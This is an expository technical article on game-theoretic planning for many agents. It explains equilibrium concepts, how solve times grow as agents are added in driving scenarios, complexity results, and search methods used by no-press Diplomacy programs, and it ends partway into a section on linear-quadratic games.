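# Game-theoretic planning for many agents: why solving takes longer as agents are added, and how planners reduce the cost

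## What a game-theoretic planner computes, and what grows with each agent

Game-theoretic planning is a method for choosing the actions of a robot, vehicle or software agent that shares its surroundings with others who have their own goals. The planner assigns an objective to every agent, including the one it controls, and computes an equilibrium, which is a set of plans, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing only its own plan. The mathematician John Nash described equilibria of this kind in 1950. Roboticists now compute them for merging cars, racing drones and robots crossing a crowd, and researchers have used related computations in programs that play the board game Diplomacy.

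The computation takes longer with every added agent, which has kept most demonstrations small. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (Qiu, Ouano and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing approaches either assume a static scene or involve about five agents or fewer. A busy junction easily holds more. The parts of the computation grow at very different rates, so the severity of the problem depends on which part one counts.

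### Predicting first, or solving for everyone together

When a car has to merge from a ramp into moving traffic, the traditional design uses one module to forecast where the other cars will go and a second to plan a path around those forecasts as if they were fixed obstacles. Chahine, Firoozi and colleagues (2023) call this predict-then-plan in *Local Non-Cooperative Games with Principled Player Selection for Scalable Motion Planning*, and contrast it with predict-and-plan. The survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) makes the same distinction between decoupled and coupled methods, and lists games as one of several ways to couple prediction and planning.

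Suppose the planner forecasts that the car behind the gap will hold its speed. The gap then closes, and the merging car waits. In bad cases the planner finds no safe path, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. But the driver behind might well have slowed down if the merging car had started to move over. The forecast was wrong because it was fixed before the planner chose a plan. *JPPD* (2026) makes the general point that when a robot and another agent compete for the same gap, a fixed forecast can contradict the plan the robot then selects. A wrong forecast can also be dangerous. *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) points out that a car may drive at a pedestrian because it trusts a forecast that the pedestrian will get out of the way.

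A game-theoretic planner solves for every agent's plan at once. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) explains that the other agents' trajectories serve as the prediction, and the trajectory of the ego agent (the one running the planner) is its best response to that prediction. The ego agent carries out only its own trajectory and has no control over the others. The prediction is only as accurate as the objectives the planner assigned to the other agents, such as a desired speed or a target lane.

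*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this helps in practice. It took the candidate trajectories of an existing planner, which assumes that surrounding cars keep a constant velocity, and re-ranked them by letting the agents respond to one another. It compared the two planners in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded driving, with learned models controlling the other cars. The score rose from 63.4 to 70.0 on 30 lane-change scenarios, but fell slightly, from 88.5 to 87.4, on 1,118 scenarios of more ordinary driving. Thirty scenarios is a small sample, and the new planner also used a better predictor, so the game may not account for all of the gain. The pattern is still plausible, because solving for the agents together should help where drivers have to negotiate, which they seldom do on an open road.

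### The trajectory game

A trajectory game has N agents and a horizon of T time steps. Agent i has a state xᵢ(t), which is a list of n numbers, and at each step it picks a control uᵢ(t), a list of m numbers. For a car the state can hold two position coordinates, speed and heading, and the control can hold acceleration and steering angle. The dynamics give the next state from the current state and control:

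xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ(t), uᵢ(t)), for t = 0, …, T−1

Each agent tries to minimize a cost summed over the horizon. Following the split that Qiu and colleagues use, the cost has a private part p and a coupling part c for every other agent:

Jᵢ = Σₜ [ pᵢ(xᵢ(t), uᵢ(t)) + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ(xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t)) ], with j running over all agents except i

The highway-merging benchmark in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) has both a private cost and a coupling cost. The private cost penalizes distance from the target lane, deviation from a reference speed and control effort. The coupling cost rewards a car for getting ahead of the others.

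Then there are the shared constraints, above all that no two cars collide. With pos for a car's position and d for the smallest safe distance, every pair i, j must satisfy

‖posᵢ(t) − posⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d at every step t

A designer can instead put collision avoidance into the coupling cost, as a penalty that grows as two agents get closer. This is easier to compute with, but unlike a hard constraint, it lets the planner trade safety margin against progress. Constraints alone are also enough to make the problem a game. In a second benchmark by Zhang and Tsiotras, cars cross an intersection with purely private costs, and only the ban on collisions links their plans.

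### Nash and generalized Nash equilibrium

Write uᵢ for the whole plan of agent i and u₋ᵢ for the plans of everyone else. A set of plans u\* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative plan uᵢ,

Jᵢ(uᵢ\*, u₋ᵢ\*) ≤ Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ\*)

In words, each plan is a best response: the cheapest plan for that agent when the others' plans stay fixed.

This definition assumes that the plans available to each agent don't depend on what the others do, but in traffic they do. If the car behind takes the gap, the merging car can no longer choose any plan that puts it there. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) build their model around this dependence in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*. The inequality above stays the same, but uᵢ now ranges only over the plans that violate no constraint given u₋ᵢ\*. The solution is called a generalized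 Nash equilibrium.

Naidja and colleagues also measure how far a pair of plans is from equilibrium by adding up the most that each driver could save by switching alone. The sum is zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so a solver can look for an equilibrium by minimizing it. They tested the planner on a closed track, with an automated Renault Zoé meeting a human driver at an intersection, and report convergence in under 50 ms. The planner is fast partly because it checks each plan against only a random sample of alternatives. The computed sum can therefore be too low but never too high, and a pair of plans that appears to be an equilibrium may still leave a driver with a better option that the sample missed.

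A game often has more than one equilibrium. In a merge, either car can go first while the other yields, and in both cases neither driver gains by deviating alone. Most solvers find only a local equilibrium, in which no agent gains from a *small* change to its own plan. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues call finding a global equilibrium generally intractable.

### Fixed sequences, rules, and replanning

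The form of a plan depends on what the agents can observe. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines the two standard cases. With open-loop strategies, every agent sees only the initial state and commits to a full sequence of controls. With feedback strategies, every agent sees the state of all agents at each step and follows a rule that maps that state to a control.

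With one agent and no disturbances, the open-loop and feedback solutions give the same trajectory. With several agents, the trajectories generally differ even when nothing unforeseen happens, according to *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024). They differ because agents can influence each other's controls in the feedback game but not in the open-loop game. In the open-loop game, the merging car treats the other car's entire control sequence as given, so edging over cannot make the other car brake. In the feedback game, the other car follows a rule that depends on where the merging car is, so the merging car can count on making it brake by edging over.

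The extra realism of a feedback equilibrium takes more computation. An open-loop equilibrium requires solving N coupled optimization problems, one per agent. A feedback equilibrium requires solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one at every time step, each of which must account for the rules that govern all later steps. *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025) notes that feedback equilibria are generally far more complicated to compute outside the special case of linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

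Many planners therefore compute open-loop plans and replan often. In this receding-horizon scheme, the planner solves the game for T steps, carries out the first control, observes where everyone went, and solves again. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) uses this scheme to let an open-loop solver react to new information. Replanning does not turn the open-loop equilibrium into a feedback one, because within each solve the merging car still cannot plan on its actions changing what the other driver does.

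Replanning limits how long a planner can spend on each plan. nuPlan replans ten times a second, which leaves 100 ms. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses a new game every 240 ms for five simulated cars. Zhang and Tsiotras raced four miniature cars on plans that typically took under 130 ms, with faster low-level controllers following each plan until the next one arrived. Le Cleac'h and colleagues needed 90 ms to solve a three-car merge, and well under 20 ms per plan when replanning. So a planner has between tens of milliseconds and a few hundred for each plan, and adding a car does not give it more time.

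### Counting for three cars and for ten

We can use the dimensions in Zhang and Tsiotras as a standard example: N cars, n = 4 states and m = 2 controls per car, and T = 20 time steps. Each car adds 20 × (4 + 2) = 120 unknowns, so three cars have 360 and ten cars have 1,200. Each car also adds 20 × 4 = 80 equations for its dynamics.

Each pair of cars has its own collision constraints, and N cars form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three cars and 45 for ten. With one constraint per pair at each of 20 time steps, there are 60 constraints for three cars and 900 for ten. The benchmark has four times as many because it covers each car with two circles and keeps every circle of one car apart from every circle of the other. With ten cars, the collision constraints outnumber the dynamics equations.

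| | Formula | 3 cars | 10 cars | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States and controls | 120N | 360 | 1,200 | 3.3× |
| Collision constraints | 10N(N−1) | 60 | 900 | 15× |
| Work of one solver step, if cubic (3 cars = 1) | N³/27 | 1 | 37 | 37× |
| Joint choices, three options per car | 3ᴺ | 27 | 59,049 | 2,187× |

The 15-fold growth in constraints somewhat overstates the computational burden, because cars at opposite ends of the scene are in no danger of colliding, and Zhang and Tsiotras's solver uses only the constraints that currently bind at each step. They still expect the growth in pairwise constraints to limit their method to a moderate number of strongly interacting agents.

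### Linear, polynomial, exponential

Researchers often write that the problem "scales poorly" without specifying what grows. The first row of the table shows the slowest growth, with the number of variables proportional to N. If computing time also grew in proportion to N, planning for ten cars would take about three times as long as planning for three, which would be a minor concern.

Solving time grows faster than the number of variables, because a solver has to work out how all the variables affect one another. A typical solver starts from a guess, approximates the game around that guess by a system of linear equations, and solves the system to get a better guess. Solving a general linear system takes work proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe time as cubic in the total number of states and controls, and their measurements against N follow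 the same curve. Good solvers reduce the work by using the fact that each time step directly affects only the next one. In the ten-car example, this replaces one system of 1,200 unknowns with about 20 systems of 60, which cuts the cubic estimate roughly 400-fold. Growth with N is still cubic, because each small system contains all the cars.

Measured solve times broadly agree. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) counts each possible intention of an agent as a separate player. In its merging scenario, increasing the number of players by a factor of 4.3 increased the solve time by a factor of 13.6 with the general-purpose solver IPOPT, and 38.5 with P-iLQR, a solver based on repeated linear-quadratic approximation. At an intersection, five times as many players increased the solve times by factors of 45.6 and 163.8, respectively. If time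 grows as a power of the number of players, these results imply a power between about 1.8 and 3.2.

Exponential growth comes instead from listing combinations. If each car can speed up, hold its speed or slow down, three cars have 27 joint choices and ten have 59,049. Combinations also multiply when the planner does not know what the other agents intend. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) define a scenario as one intent for each agent other than the ego agent. With two possible intents per agent, there are 4 scenarios for three cars and 512 for ten. Similarly, with N agents including the ego agent, there are 2ᴺ⁻¹ ways to choose which of the others to include in the game. Computing an exact feedback equilibrium for every possible state also takes exponential time and memory.

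Whether solving time grows cubically or exponentially matters because the remedies differ. If we extrapolate from the 90 ms that Le Cleac'h and colleagues measured for three cars, ten cars would take about 3.3 seconds with cubic growth and more than three minutes with growth like 3ᴺ. Better code, parallel hardware or a smaller game might bring the cubic estimate within the 100 ms deadline. Doubling the number of cars to 20 would multiply the cubic estimate by eight and the exponential one by 59,049. Chahine and colleagues state both that complexity grows cubically and that large-scale planning is intractable. Both can be true, because "intractable" there means too slow for a 100 ms deadline, not that the work grows exponentially.

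Solvers with polynomial-time steps skip most of the exponentially long list by refining one guess until they reach a nearby equilibrium. In tests by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, the solution depended on the solver's initial strategies, so the starting guess may determine whether the merging car goes ahead or behind. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) states that methods that enumerate all trajectories scale poorly, while methods based on optimization can get stuck in local minima.

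### How many steps, and whether they end

Total solving time is the time per step multiplied by the number of steps, and the number of steps is much harder to predict. For two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report under 8 ms per step and under 0.25 seconds in total, which suggests around thirty steps. They have no theoretical bound on the number of steps and no guarantee that the solver converges from an arbitrary starting point. A single-agent optimizer can check that every step lowers the cost, but in a game, a step that lowers one agent's cost may raise another's, so there is usually no single quantity that must decrease at every step.

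The number of rounds also depends on what the agents are doing. In Liu and Liu's intersection example, the number of cars stays at five, but one of their two algorithms needs more rounds and more time while the cars are close together in the middle. Their planner starts each solve from the previous solution and takes only a few steps before the next deadline. The error is small while the cars are far apart and grows as they come together, which is when accuracy matters most.

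Stopping early can still be worthwhile. Distelzweig and colleagues run a fixed ten rounds of responses. On one set of mostly routine scenarios, the score rose from 89.9 after the first round to 90.9 after the tenth, while the run time rose from 183 to 257 ms. The planner spends most of the run time forecasting and generating candidates, before any game begins.

Convergence also doesn't prove that the solver has found an equilibrium. Fast solvers look for a point that satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, meaning roughly that every agent's cost is flat there along the directions its constraints allow. Such a point can be a local minimum for every agent, but it can also be a saddle point, where some agent could still lower its cost. Zhang and Tsiotras added a test that certifies local minima. Without a correction to the solver's steps, many converged solutions failed the test, and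 they failed more often as cars were added.

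## Exhaustive solution: state grids and the payoff tables of seven-player Diplomacy

The most direct way to solve a game is to work out the answer for every possible situation, meaning every joint state of the agents in a trajectory game or every combination of choices in a game of discrete choices. With two or three cars, a list of joint states is already too large for any computer. Diplomacy has more combinations per turn than a computer could ever go through, but programs play it well by listing a tiny fraction of them.

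### A value for every joint state

Let x be the joint state, which puts the states of all N agents into one list of N × n numbers. The value function Vᵢ(t, x) is the cost that agent i still has to pay from time t onwards if the agents are in joint state x and all of them follow their equilibrium feedback strategies. Write ℓᵢ for agent i's cost per unit of time, f for the rate at which the joint state changes, and uᵢ for agent i's control at that one moment. Each agent then has one equation:

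−∂Vᵢ/∂t = min over uᵢ of [ ℓᵢ(x, uᵢ, u₋ᵢ\*) + ∇Vᵢ · f(x, uᵢ, u₋ᵢ\*) ]

These are the coupled Hamilton-Jacobi equations. The bracket adds agent i's immediate cost to the effect of the current controls on its future cost. The gradient ∇Vᵢ measures how much that future cost changes when the joint state shifts slightly, for example when the other car in a merge slows down a little. Agent i picks the control that minimizes the sum. The other agents' controls u₋ᵢ\* also appear in the bracket, and each comes from the same kind of minimization with a different value function, so a solver has to handle all N equations together.

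A grid method picks evenly spaced values for every number in x and stores Vᵢ for every combination. It starts at the end of the horizon, where no cost remains, and works backwards. At each cell it finds an equilibrium of the one-step game, moves the joint state forward under the equilibrium controls, and looks up the later cost in the values already stored. The finished table covers every state the agents could reach, so the planner only has to look up its control while driving.

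The difficulty is the number of grid cells. The table's figures are for the four-state cars from the standard example, with 50 points per dimension, four bytes per stored number and a computer that processes a billion cells per second.

| Cars | Dimensions | Cells | Memory for all value functions | Time for one backward step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.25 million | 25 MB | 6 ms |
| 2 | 8 | 3.9 × 10¹³ | 312 TB | 11 hours |
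| 3 | 12 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 billion TB | 7,700 years |

Every extra car multiplies the number of cells by 50⁴, or 6.25 million. A coarser grid doesn't help much. With 10 points along 100 metres of road, neighbouring points are 11 metres apart, which is more than two car lengths, and three cars still need 10¹² cells. Symmetry sometimes helps more. On empty tarmac, only the two cars' relative position, relative heading and speeds matter, which cuts eight dimensions to five and the grid to 312 million cells. But lanes and destinations break the symmetry, and a third car still adds four dimensions. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues avoid the grid by computing a solution only near one trajectory.

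### How far grids and neural networks reach

Most current work with these equations deals with an easier game, in which a controller tries to keep a system out of danger and an adversarial disturbance tries to push it in. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so a single value function serves both. Researchers call this Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Even for this game, *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) describes grid methods as accurate but restricted to relatively low-dimensional systems. At 50 points per dimension, one value function takes 62.5 GB in six dimensions and 3.1 TB in seven, which suggests where the limit is.

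DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network's output violates the equation, at sampled states and times. Memory use then depends on the size of the network rather than the number of grid cells. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions.

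The 80-dimensional result is not a solution for 20 cars, even though 20 cars with four state variables each would also have 80 dimensions. The benchmarks have two sides and one value function. If every car has its own objective, the game needs 20 coupled value functions and an equilibrium among 20 agents at every sampled state.

The neural versions also lose some of the grid's certainty. *ConDR* (2026) points out that they recover the exact value function only as the residual approaches zero over the whole domain, so a real controller needs protection against states that the network misclassifies. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe states as the system gets more complex. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability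 Analysis* (2026) still lists high dimension as an obstacle to practical computation, whatever the task.

### Payoff tables

A planner can do without a grid if it compares only a few options per agent. It can use a payoff table, which lists each agent's payoff for every combination of options. For N agents with k options each, the table has N × kᴺ entries. If each car can keep its lane, speed up, brake, move left or move right, the table has 375 entries for three cars and about 98 million for ten.

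A laptop can store the table's 98 million numbers, but filling the table is harder because the planner has to simulate nearly ten million combinations. At one microsecond each, this takes ten seconds, about a hundred times as long as nuPlan allows for a plan. The five manoeuvres also cover only one decision. With two decisions in a row, each car has 25 options, and the table for ten cars grows to about 10¹⁵ entries.

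Some games don't need the full table. If an agent's cost is a private part plus one coupling part for each other agent, as in the trajectory games above, then ten cars with five manoeuvres each have 50 private costs and 90 × 25 = 2,250 coupling costs. The planner can add up the relevant ones to get the costs of any combination of manoeuvres. This avoids storing the full table, but doesn't solve the separate problem of finding an equilibrium.

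### What the hardness theorems prove

A payoff table may have no equilibrium in which every agent picks one option for certain, as in rock-paper-scissors. Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists if agents can randomize, but his proof gives no efficient way to find it.

This problem belongs to a class called PPAD. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) describes the class as problems for which a parity or fixed-point argument guarantees a solution but nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every other problem in the class.

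Finding an exact Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for *two* players with a table of rational payoffs, a theorem that *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) credits to Chen, Deng and Teng. Allowing a small error doesn't necessarily make the problem easier. If each of two players has r options and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, finding strategies from which neither player can gain more than 1/r by deviating is still PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD, according to *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026). Looking for a particular kind of equilibrium doesn't help either. Each equilibrium of a typical two-player game has an index of +1 or −1, and *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding one with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class that contains PPAD.

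With three or more players, the probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be irrational numbers, which a computer can't write out in full, and finding an exact equilibrium becomes complete for a different class, FIXP. Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players and for more, according to *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025). The paper also presents an algorithm that repeatedly divides the space of strategies and is guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Earlier methods for many players either scaled poorly or lacked this guarantee.

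These theorems concern the worst case over all payoff tables, and the table for a motorway merge is not a worst case. An efficient algorithm for all tables would be a major surprise, but the theorems don't rule one out. The most important point for planning is that they measure difficulty relative to the size of the table, which already includes the factor kᴺ. Adding agents makes the table larger, but finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when the table has only two players.

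Two-player zero-sum games are the main exception, because linear programming solves them in polynomial time. Zero-sum games with three players are at least as hard as general two-player games, because any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. Diplomacy is zero-sum, but because it has seven players, this does not make it easier to solve.

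### Why correlated equilibria are easier

A planner can also ask for less than a Nash equilibrium. Imagine a mediator, such as a traffic light, that draws a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part. If no agent can gain by disobeying, the distribution is a correlated equilibrium. Write p(a) for the probability of the combination a. For every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative b, the condition is

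Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × [ vᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − vᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≤ 0, summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ

where vᵢ is agent i's payoff. The payoffs are known numbers, so the condition is linear in the unknown probabilities, and a linear program can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the table. A Nash equilibrium has to satisfy the same inequalities, but the agents must also randomize independently, so that p(a) is the product of one probability per agent. That product makes the problem nonlinear.

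Ten cars with five manoeuvres each have 9.8 million unknown probabilities but only 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 of these inequalities. An algorithm by Papadimitriou and Roughgarden uses this imbalance to find a correlated equilibrium without listing all the combinations. According to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm requires that each player has a manageable number of options and that expected payoffs are quick to compute when players randomize independently. Costs that split into pairs meet the second condition.

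A *coarse* correlated equilibrium has still weaker requirements. Each agent decides whether to obey its recommendation before hearing it, and obeying only has to be at least as good for the agent as committing to any one fixed action. This leaves 50 inequalities for the ten cars.

Both concepts require a mediator. Suppose two cars meet at a merge. Going first is worth 2, yielding to the other car is worth 1, both yielding is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10 to each car. A mediator that flips a coin to decide who goes gives each car 1.5 on average, with no collisions. In the Nash equilibrium where both cars randomize, each goes with probability 2/13, they collide 2.4% of the time, and each averages only 0.15. If the cars try to follow the mediator's solution by each flipping its own coin, they collide a quarter of the time. An agent that computes a correlated equilibrium and then plays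 its part alone therefore can't be sure that the result is an equilibrium.

The computational advantage of correlated equilibria also has limits. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that computing approximate correlated equilibria is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where players choose from continuous sets bounded by linear constraints. The problem is hard even for two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own choices, if the answer has to be a reasonably short list of combinations. Car trajectories also come from continuous sets, so the argument for correlated equilibria is much stronger when a car picks one of five manoeuvres than when it chooses steering and acceleration freely.

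### Regret matching

Regret matching is a simple procedure that finds coarse correlated equilibria by repeated play. Every agent keeps a running regret for each of its actions, which measures how much better it would have done by always playing that action. In each round, agents draw actions from their current probabilities πᵢ, and each agent updates all its regrets:

Rᵢ(a) ← Rᵢ(a) + vᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) vᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ)

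In the next round, it plays each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no regret is positive, it plays every action with equal probability.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to play each of three actions, which would have scored 0.30, 0.21 and 0.09 against the actions the other agents just drew. Subtracting their average, 0.20, gives regrets of 0.10, 0.01 and −0.11. The agent now plays the first action with probability 91%, the second with 9% and the third not at all.

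With high probability, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. At zero, no agent would have done better by playing one fixed action throughout, so the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the agents' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed in general with more players.

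Each round also takes little computation, because an agent only evaluates its own actions against the one combination of actions that the others drew. The work per round therefore grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of options instead of their product. For ten cars with five manoeuvres each, that is 50 evaluations instead of 9.8 million.

### Searching a small part of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe with 75 provinces. Each player starts with three or four units, and the aim is to hold 18 of the 34 provinces that contain supply centres. Players write orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can help another player's unit attack or defend, so players need allies. In the no-press variant, which the programs here play, players can signal only through their moves.

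A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player may control up to 17 units. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that one player often has more than 10²⁰ legal actions, where an action is a full set of orders for that player's units. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) estimates that all seven players together have 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal combinations per turn, which is far too many for a full payoff table.

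Almost all of these combinations are pointless, though, and people's games show which ones are not. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a neural network called DipNet to imitate more than 150,000 human games. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, improved the network and added a search. Their program, SearchBot, does the following on every turn:

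1. For each player, it takes the actions that the network considers most likely, usually five for each unit the player controls.
2. To value a combination, it lets the network play all seven sides for two or three more rounds of movement and then estimates the final scores.
3. It runs regret matching for 256 to 4,096 rounds on this small game.
4. It draws its own action from the probabilities in the last round.

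On the first turn, six players have three units each and Russia has four, so the small game has 15⁶ × 20, or about 228 million, combinations of actions. One round of regret matching needs 6 × 15 + 20 = 110 evaluations. At 2,048 rounds, a common setting, the search evaluates at most 0.1% of these combinations.

That was enough to change the program's play considerably. In a published run for the opening turn, with eight candidates per player, the network gave Turkey's most popular opening a probability of 62%. Search cut this to 3% and raised a variant that sends one army to Armenia from 25% to 83%. The estimated difference in final score between the two openings was only about one percentage point.

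The search took between 2 and 20 minutes per turn on one graphics processor and eight processor cores. This was fast enough for the website where SearchBot competed, where players usually have 24 hours for a turn. A car that replans every 100 ms has less than a thousandth of the time that even the shortest search took.

### Results against people and programs

Seven equally skilled players would each average a score of 1/7, or 14.3%. Gray and colleagues entered SearchBot anonymously in 116 games against people, where it scored 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and ranked 17th of 901 players. The team kept fixing bugs and updating the model during the three months of play, so the score covers several versions. Against six copies of DipNet, the improved network scored 20.2% without search and SearchBot scored 51.1%, so most of the gain came from search.

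Gray and colleagues also built BRBot, which plans without computing an equilibrium. It assumes that the other players follow the network and picks the best reply, which is a form of predict-then-plan. Against six copies of the network, whose behaviour it predicts perfectly, BRBot scored 69.3%, while SearchBot scored only 52.7%. SearchBot's equilibrium search held up better when the other players were also responding. One SearchBot among six BRBots scored 17.2%, while one BRBot among six SearchBots scored 11.1%.

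It is less clear how exploitable SearchBot is. Two leading human players took turns playing against six copies of it and scored 5.7% over 35 games, compared with 39.1% against DipNet. But a program trained specifically to beat an imitation of SearchBot scored at least 42% against that imitation. The imitation was weaker than the original, so this result probably overstates how exploitable SearchBot is, but it is still a reason not to call SearchBot unexploitable based on 35 games.

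### Actions the search never considers

Sampling candidate actions provides no guarantee about the actions left out. SearchBot played worst in endgames, where it sometimes kept attacking players it needed as allies against a leader. Gray and colleagues confirmed that in some of these positions none of the sampled actions could have prevented the loss. Players have more units late in the game, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of units. A fixed number of candidates per unit therefore covers a smaller share of the possible actions as units are added.

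Bakhtin and colleagues' program DORA addresses this with a method called double oracle. It first finds an equilibrium among the candidate actions. It then generates up to 10,000 variations on a player's good actions by changing the orders of units close to one another, adds the variation that does best against the equilibrium, and solves again. Checking one player's alternatives against fixed opponents takes much less computation than adding those alternatives to the payoff table for all players. With 50 candidates per player, the table has 2,500 combinations for two players and about 780 billion for seven, so in the full game DORA estimates the values by sampling.

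DORA learned entirely by playing against itself. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players with an adjusted score of 78% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected of an equally strong player, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each was outnumbered six to one.

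The likely explanation is that seven-player Diplomacy has many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria can fail when combined. Two allies may do equally well with either one attacking and the other supporting, but if both choose to support, there is no attack. Gray and colleagues had checked for this problem in SearchBot by averaging strategies from independent searches, and found that the average was still close to a Nash equilibrium. But those searches all started from the same network trained on human games, which probably steered them towards the same conventions. More computing time would not have fixed DORA's problem, because its strategy was good when the other players were also DORA.

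Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore changed what the search maximizes. In place of the expected score uᵢ, each player maximizes

uᵢ(π) − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is a policy that imitates people and D measures how far the player's own strategy πᵢ departs from it (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). A large λ gives human-like play, and a small λ gives play that mostly pursues the score. The program, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of values of λ and uses a small one itself. It considers up to 30 candidates per player. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a large language model to play Diplomacy, still presents this kind of anchored search as a typical way to compute an equilibrium.

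In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26%, the best averages among participants with more than two games. DORA scored 13%, and a new version of BRBot scored 23%. The standard errors were about four points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone does not clearly separate BRBot from Diplodocus. In a larger test against a mixed population of programs, the Diplodocus versions scored 28–29% and BRBot scored 18%. So the evidence that equilibrium search beats relying on a good forecast of human players comes mostly from games among programs.

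### Search with more than two players since Diplodocus

The most striking recent results are still for games with two sides. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports the first superhuman program for Stratego, a two-player game with hidden pieces. Its methods also beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a three-player card game in which two players team up against the third. For games without hidden information, *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) extends a leading two-player search algorithm to more players and finds that it outperforms the main many-player alternatives. However, the extended algorithm can't rely on the minimax theorem, which ensures that a player in a two-player zero-sum game can secure a fixed value whatever the opponent does.

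Poker programs faced a similar gap. They compute a rough strategy for the whole game in advance and refine it during play for the situation at hand, much as SearchBot refines its network's policy. In two-player games, theorems guarantee that suitable refinement makes a strategy no easier to exploit, because whatever the opponent gains, the program loses. Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, had no such guarantee, because with three or more players, one player's change of strategy can move money from a second player to a third.

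Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prove the first guarantee for three or more players acting independently. They measure a set of strategies by the most any one player could gain by deviating, and bound how much a refinement can increase that gain. The program computes the bound after each search and keeps the old strategy if the bound is too high. In three-player versions of the miniature poker games Kuhn and Leduc, search without this check made the strategies noticeably easier to exploit in 80% of updates for Kuhn and 12% for Leduc. The check rejected all of these updates, but also many harmless ones. With six players, the check took 27 seconds after a 170-minute search. It requires an exact best response for every opponent within the part of the game being refined, and Gray and colleagues consider exact best responses intractable in full Diplomacy.

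## Linear-quadratic approximation: two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection

A game with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost for every agent needs no grid, even when agents use feedback strategies. Its value functions are also quadratic, so a solver can store each one as a matrix and a vector. For three cars with four states each, the matrix has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, compared with 2.4 × 10²⁰ cells in the grid.

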